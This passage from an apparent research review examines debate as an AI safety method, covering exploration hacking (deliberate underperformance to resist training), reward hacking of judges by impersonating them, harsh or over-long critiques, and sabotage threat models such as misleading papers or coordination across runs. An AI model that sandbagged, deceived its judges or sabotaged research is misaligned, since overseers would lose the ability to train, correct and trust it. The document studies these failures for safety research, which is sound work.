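Exploration hacking has so far appeared only in models that researchers deliberately set up to do it. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) trained models to underperform selectively, and these models resisted reinforcement learning meant to bring out their abilities. They also found that current frontier models can reason explicitly about holding back when they have enough information about their training. They conclude that exploration hacking is a possible failure of sufficiently capable models.

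Brown, Kirch and colleagues (2026) studied the same problem in debate, using small models set up to underperform on health questions. In a simplified one-round debate, training removed the behaviour more slowly when the judge penalised it less reliably. In a fuller version, performance recovered more slowly when debates were longer. The debaters were not skilled at underperforming, and the judges usually penalised them for it, but the behaviour persisted, mainly because progress on other topics stopped carrying over to health questions. Deliberate underperformance can therefore slow training even if the judge notices it. However, these results come from multiple-choice questions and models much weaker than the agent in the safety case.

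### Whether equilibrium play is honest

Nobody can check directly whether a superhuman system's answers are true, so Buhl and colleagues compare them with the answers an imaginary procedure, M, would give. M expands every argument and counterargument in a debate and asks a judge about every branch. With ten possible arguments at each of six levels, M would take a million judgements for one question. They hypothesise that M would give correct answers, and need the real protocol to reach nearly the same answers by following a single branch.

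That last step depends on the prover-estimator theorem, which was unpublished when Buhl and colleagues wrote and which requires stable arguments. They leave the evidence for stability blank.

M itself might also be wrong. Some research judgements come from experience with many examples, and a researcher may be unable to defend them step by step. And a false claim might have a convincing step-by-step defence. For example, a debater could use "safe" to mean "passed our tests" in one sub-claim and "unable to cause harm" in another, and a judge who sees only the question at the bottom of one branch would not notice.

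The judge in most training debates would be a model that imitates people, because training needs more verdicts than people could give. Its verdicts can be wrong because people would misjudge the question or because the model imitates them inaccurately. Random errors should average out during training, but the debaters would learn to exploit systematic ones, such as a preference for confident language. Developers can measure these errors in mathematics, where they know the answers, but the measurements may not carry over to research questions. Buhl and colleagues expect this to be one of the hardest parts of the safety case.

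### Low stakes and the limit on regret

The remaining two claims concern deployment, when the agent gets questions unlike those in training and might deliberately behave differently. Online training keeps correcting it, but after a delay, so the argument requires that the agent can't do much damage in the meantime.

Christiano (2021), in *Low Stakes Alignment*, made this condition precise. Let ρ be the most value that any single decision could cost, and let k be the delay before retraining, measured in decisions. *Regret* is the total value that an aligned system would have produced over T decisions, minus the value that the actual system produced. With a perfect training signal, the aim is to keep regret to roughly

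ρ × k × √T

The situation is low-stakes if ρ × k, the damage the system can do before retraining, is small compared with the total value at stake. Debate training doesn't give a perfect signal, so Buhl and colleagues add a term for the share of wrong answers that remains in equilibrium, which they write as ε′:

ρ × k × √T + ρ × ε′ × T

Both expressions leave out a constant factor. If that factor and ρ are both 1, k is 10 and ε′ is 1%, the limit grows as follows.

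| Decisions | Regret from the delay | Regret from remaining errors | Average per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 0.11 |
| 1 million | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0.02 |
| 100 million | 100,000 | 1 million | 0.011 |

The delay's effect per decision shrinks as the system runs longer, but the remaining errors still add a loss of 0.01 per decision. If one decision could cause a loss of 50,000, as when an agent leaks a company's secrets, the limits would all be 50,000 times higher and would probably exceed the project's total value.

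Buhl and colleagues think their research agent plausibly meets the condition. It can affect the outside world only through its papers, and they assume it is only slightly superhuman. They also assume that effective sabotage takes at least Z bad actions, and that the agent's error rate is too low for it to take that many in one run.

The average error rate alone doesn't establish this. Suppose a run has 1,000 actions, the error rate is 1% and sabotage takes 50 bad actions. If errors are independent, the chance of 50 or more in a run is far below one in a billion. But an agent that makes no errors in four runs out of five and takes 50 bad actions in the fifth also has an average error rate of 1%. Buhl and colleagues assume that the errors are as harmful as possible, so the calculation should also allow them to be concentrated in a few runs.

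They list other ways the argument could fail. Online training may give the agent new abilities that let it commit sabotage in fewer actions. The agent might write papers that mislead without saying anything false, interfere with the resets, or coordinate with later runs because they use the same model. For systems whose single decisions can do great harm, the last two claims fail, because developers can't wait for online training to correct a mistake. They judge the overall argument to be "not strong with current techniques".

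### What DeepMind's training runs found

Early attempts to train debaters did not clearly help judges. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) reported the first improvement. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), which Google DeepMind published in August 2026, is the most informative test so far of what debate training does. RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, is training in which another model's verdicts provide the reward. The study used larger models, a task with room for improvement, and debaters that choose their own answers.

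Kenton and colleagues trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition-style mathematics problems. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that they never updated and that solves about 66% of the problems on its own. The model in training plays two roles and learns from both. As Alice, it writes a solution, and as Bob, it writes a short critique. The judge then votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is correct. If six votes go to Alice, she earns 0.75 and Bob earns 0.25. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure results.

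Debate reached a peak accuracy of 74.7% on problems held out of training, compared with 72.6% for a baseline in which Alice faces the judge without Bob and 77.3% for training on the correct answers. Debate recovered about 45% of the gap between the baseline and training on the correct answers.

The change over time matters more than the 2-point difference. In the baseline, Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy fell, because she had learned to fool the judge by adding comments that impersonated the judge or Bob. By the time training was 30% complete, about 90% of her answers contained such comments. The judge's verdicts became less and less accurate. With debate, they stayed accurate for much longer, and Alice's accuracy stayed near its peak. A developer without correct answers can't tell when to stop training, so a method that doesn't get worse with time is valuable.

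Several details weaken the comparison. Kenton and colleagues ran the baseline three times, debate four times with varying settings, and training on correct answers once. They estimate a 99.87% probability that debate has the higher peak, but acknowledge this is overconfident because their calculation treats several answers to the same problem as independent. They also trained the debaters at a quarter of the baseline's learning rate to keep the game stable, and used only half of the debate data to train Alice's solutions. Slower learning may therefore explain some of the delay in fooling the judge, and measuring how much would require a baseline slowed by the same amount.

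Debate worked only after the researchers restricted Bob. In early runs without a word limit, his critiques grew longer and he soon won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. Limits of 50 to 150 words stopped this, though they also keep Bob from explaining subtle errors properly. Kenton and colleagues think debaters will exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. Training also made Bob attack solutions even when the prompt told him to confirm correct ones, because attacking earned reward.

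A judge who rewards length is a problem for the claim that equilibrium play is honest, because Bob's best response is then a long critique whether or not Alice is wrong. Training that gets closer to equilibrium would make him less honest. The theorems avoid this by assuming a judge who answers the final questions accurately.

### Why a steady win rate does not show equilibrium

If Alice wins 60% of debates both halfway through training and at the end, perhaps neither debater can improve further, or both may have improved by the same amount, or both may have stopped trying strategies that would work. KataGo won half of its games against copies of itself throughout training, but an attacker could beat it 97% of the time.

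Kenton and colleagues recognised this and had debaters from different stages of training play each other. Alice improved against a fixed Bob for about the first 40% of training, and Bob improved against a fixed Alice for about the first 25%. After those points they saw no consistent progress and no clear cycles. This rules out some kinds of hidden change, but each debater met only opponents from stages within 5% of its own, which had learned from nearly the same debates and probably shared its blind spots.

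A stronger test would adapt the method that exposed KataGo:

1. Freeze the final Alice, train a new Bob against her until he stops improving, and record how much more he earns than the final Bob did.
2. Freeze the final Bob and train a new Alice against him in the same way.
3. Take the larger of the two gains. The pair can't be closer to equilibrium than that.

For example, if Alice earns 0.60 against the final Bob but 0.45 against a new one, the final Bob was at least 0.15 short of his best response. The test measures exploitability separately for each role because the roles have different rules.

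As with the Go attackers, finding no gain would be weaker evidence than finding one. A new Bob built from the same model might avoid the same strategies as the old one, for the same reason. The test would be more convincing if some of the new debaters came from a different model. Researchers could also teach Alice a known weakness and check that the test finds it.

Even a successful test would fall far short of what the theorem requires. In the previous section's example, each debater had to be within about 0.00004 of its best result, on a scale from roughly −1 to 1. If every debate ended in 1 or −1, estimating an average result that precisely with 95% confidence would take about 2.4 billion debates.

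### Critics that mislead and judges that don't check

In *RL on Debate Games Shows Proposal Accuracy Uplift Alongside Judge Hacking*, Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) trained an open model, Qwen3-30B, on easier mathematics problems with a much smaller judge, Llama 3.1 8B. Alice's accuracy rose to a level between that of a baseline without a critic and that of training on correct answers. But the judge increasingly rejected correct solutions, because Bob learned to attack every solution in harsh, emotional language. In a longer version of the debate, he first agreed that the solution looked correct, then denounced it in the final turn, when Alice could no longer reply.

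Alice could keep improving because training reinforces answers that score better than her others. If the judge accepted 10% of her correct solutions and 2% of her wrong ones, correct solutions would still earn more reward on average. But training would stop favouring correct solutions if Bob learned to get every solution rejected. Wells and colleagues blame the rules, which always reward Bob for rejection and give him the last word. They suggest penalising false criticisms or having both debaters make their final statements at the same time. They describe their results, which come from one random seed and one dataset, as signs of life.

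In both studies, critics exploit weak judges, but the results differ on whether the judge stays accurate. DeepMind's word limit, stronger judge and harder problems may each explain part of the difference.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, examined when a critic helps a judge, without training any of the models. A strong model answered programming or logic problems and defended its answers, and a weaker model judged them with or without a critic. They scored the judges so that correct and incorrect answers counted equally, which meant a judge couldn't do well by approving everything. They also reviewed how often a judge that reached the right verdict had checked the arguments for itself.

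| Debater and judge | Task | Change in judge's score with a critic (points) | Judge checked, no critic | Judge checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | logic | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | logic | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | programming | +14.0 (+7.3 with a simpler prompt) | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | programming | +1.4 (not significant) | 82% | 31% |
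| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | programming | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% | 53% |

In the top three pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, and the judge treated its criticism as something to check. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to repeat what the critic said. Because both conditions failed in the same pairings, the experiment can't show which matters more, and five pairings are too few to establish a rule. An update, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), describes the condition as a minimum level of ability in the judge.

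A capable critic is easy to supply when overseeing capable models, so the more serious concern is whether the judge is willing and able to check the arguments. More capable debaters may make arguments that are harder to check, and a judge who can't check them has to choose whom to believe.

Researchers also disagree about whether Bob, the critic, needs training. In *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization*, Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026) imitated training with less compute by sampling many solutions and critiques and favouring those that did best with the judge. Without a critic, choosing solutions this way sometimes made them more convincing but less accurate. Adding a critic fixed this on programming problems. Optimising the critic brought no measurable gain, though the samples were too small to rule out a modest one. In DeepMind's preliminary runs, by contrast, debate with a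 critic that received no training did no better than the baseline.

The results may be compatible, because picking the best of ten samples puts much less pressure on a fixed critic than a long training run, in which Alice can learn what the critic always misses. If a fixed critic is enough, the benefit comes from having a second opinion, and the experiments provide little evidence about equilibrium.

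### What would have to be shown

The experiments with DeepMind's models, and those of Wells, Elasky and Gould, all used a critic that argues against a complete answer. The safety case relies on a different game, in which Bob assigns probabilities to sub-claims, so these results can't confirm its theorem. Guan and Hou (2026) describe *When Debate Fails* as the first work to train language models on that game from start to finish. They carefully matched the rewards to the theory and still report misaligned incentives, which is a reason not to assume that training will find the honest equilibrium.

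Before the theorem could support a safety case, someone would need to train debaters on this game and run the frozen-opponent test on both. The gains would have to be tiny (0.01 would be 250 times too large for the example above), or theorists would have to prove a version of the theorem that tolerates larger ones. Developers would also need a test for exploration hacking that reliably finds it in models built to do it, and then finds nothing in the model they want to use.

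Developers who base a safety case on debate would have to measure the judge's errors on the short final questions it decides, after the debaters have had a long time to look for its weaknesses. They would also need to know how many real research questions have stable arguments. Most of the debate experiments used mathematics, code and logic, where answers are easy to check. Kenton and colleagues expect that judges may find it much harder to tell sound arguments from merely plausible ones in other subjects.

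Developers could avoid part of the problem by choosing a protocol that relies less on training. In Li and colleagues' protocol, for example, an ordinary program can sometimes play Bob, and then Bob is not a trained model that could hold back. Alice could still sabotage research by withholding her best ideas.
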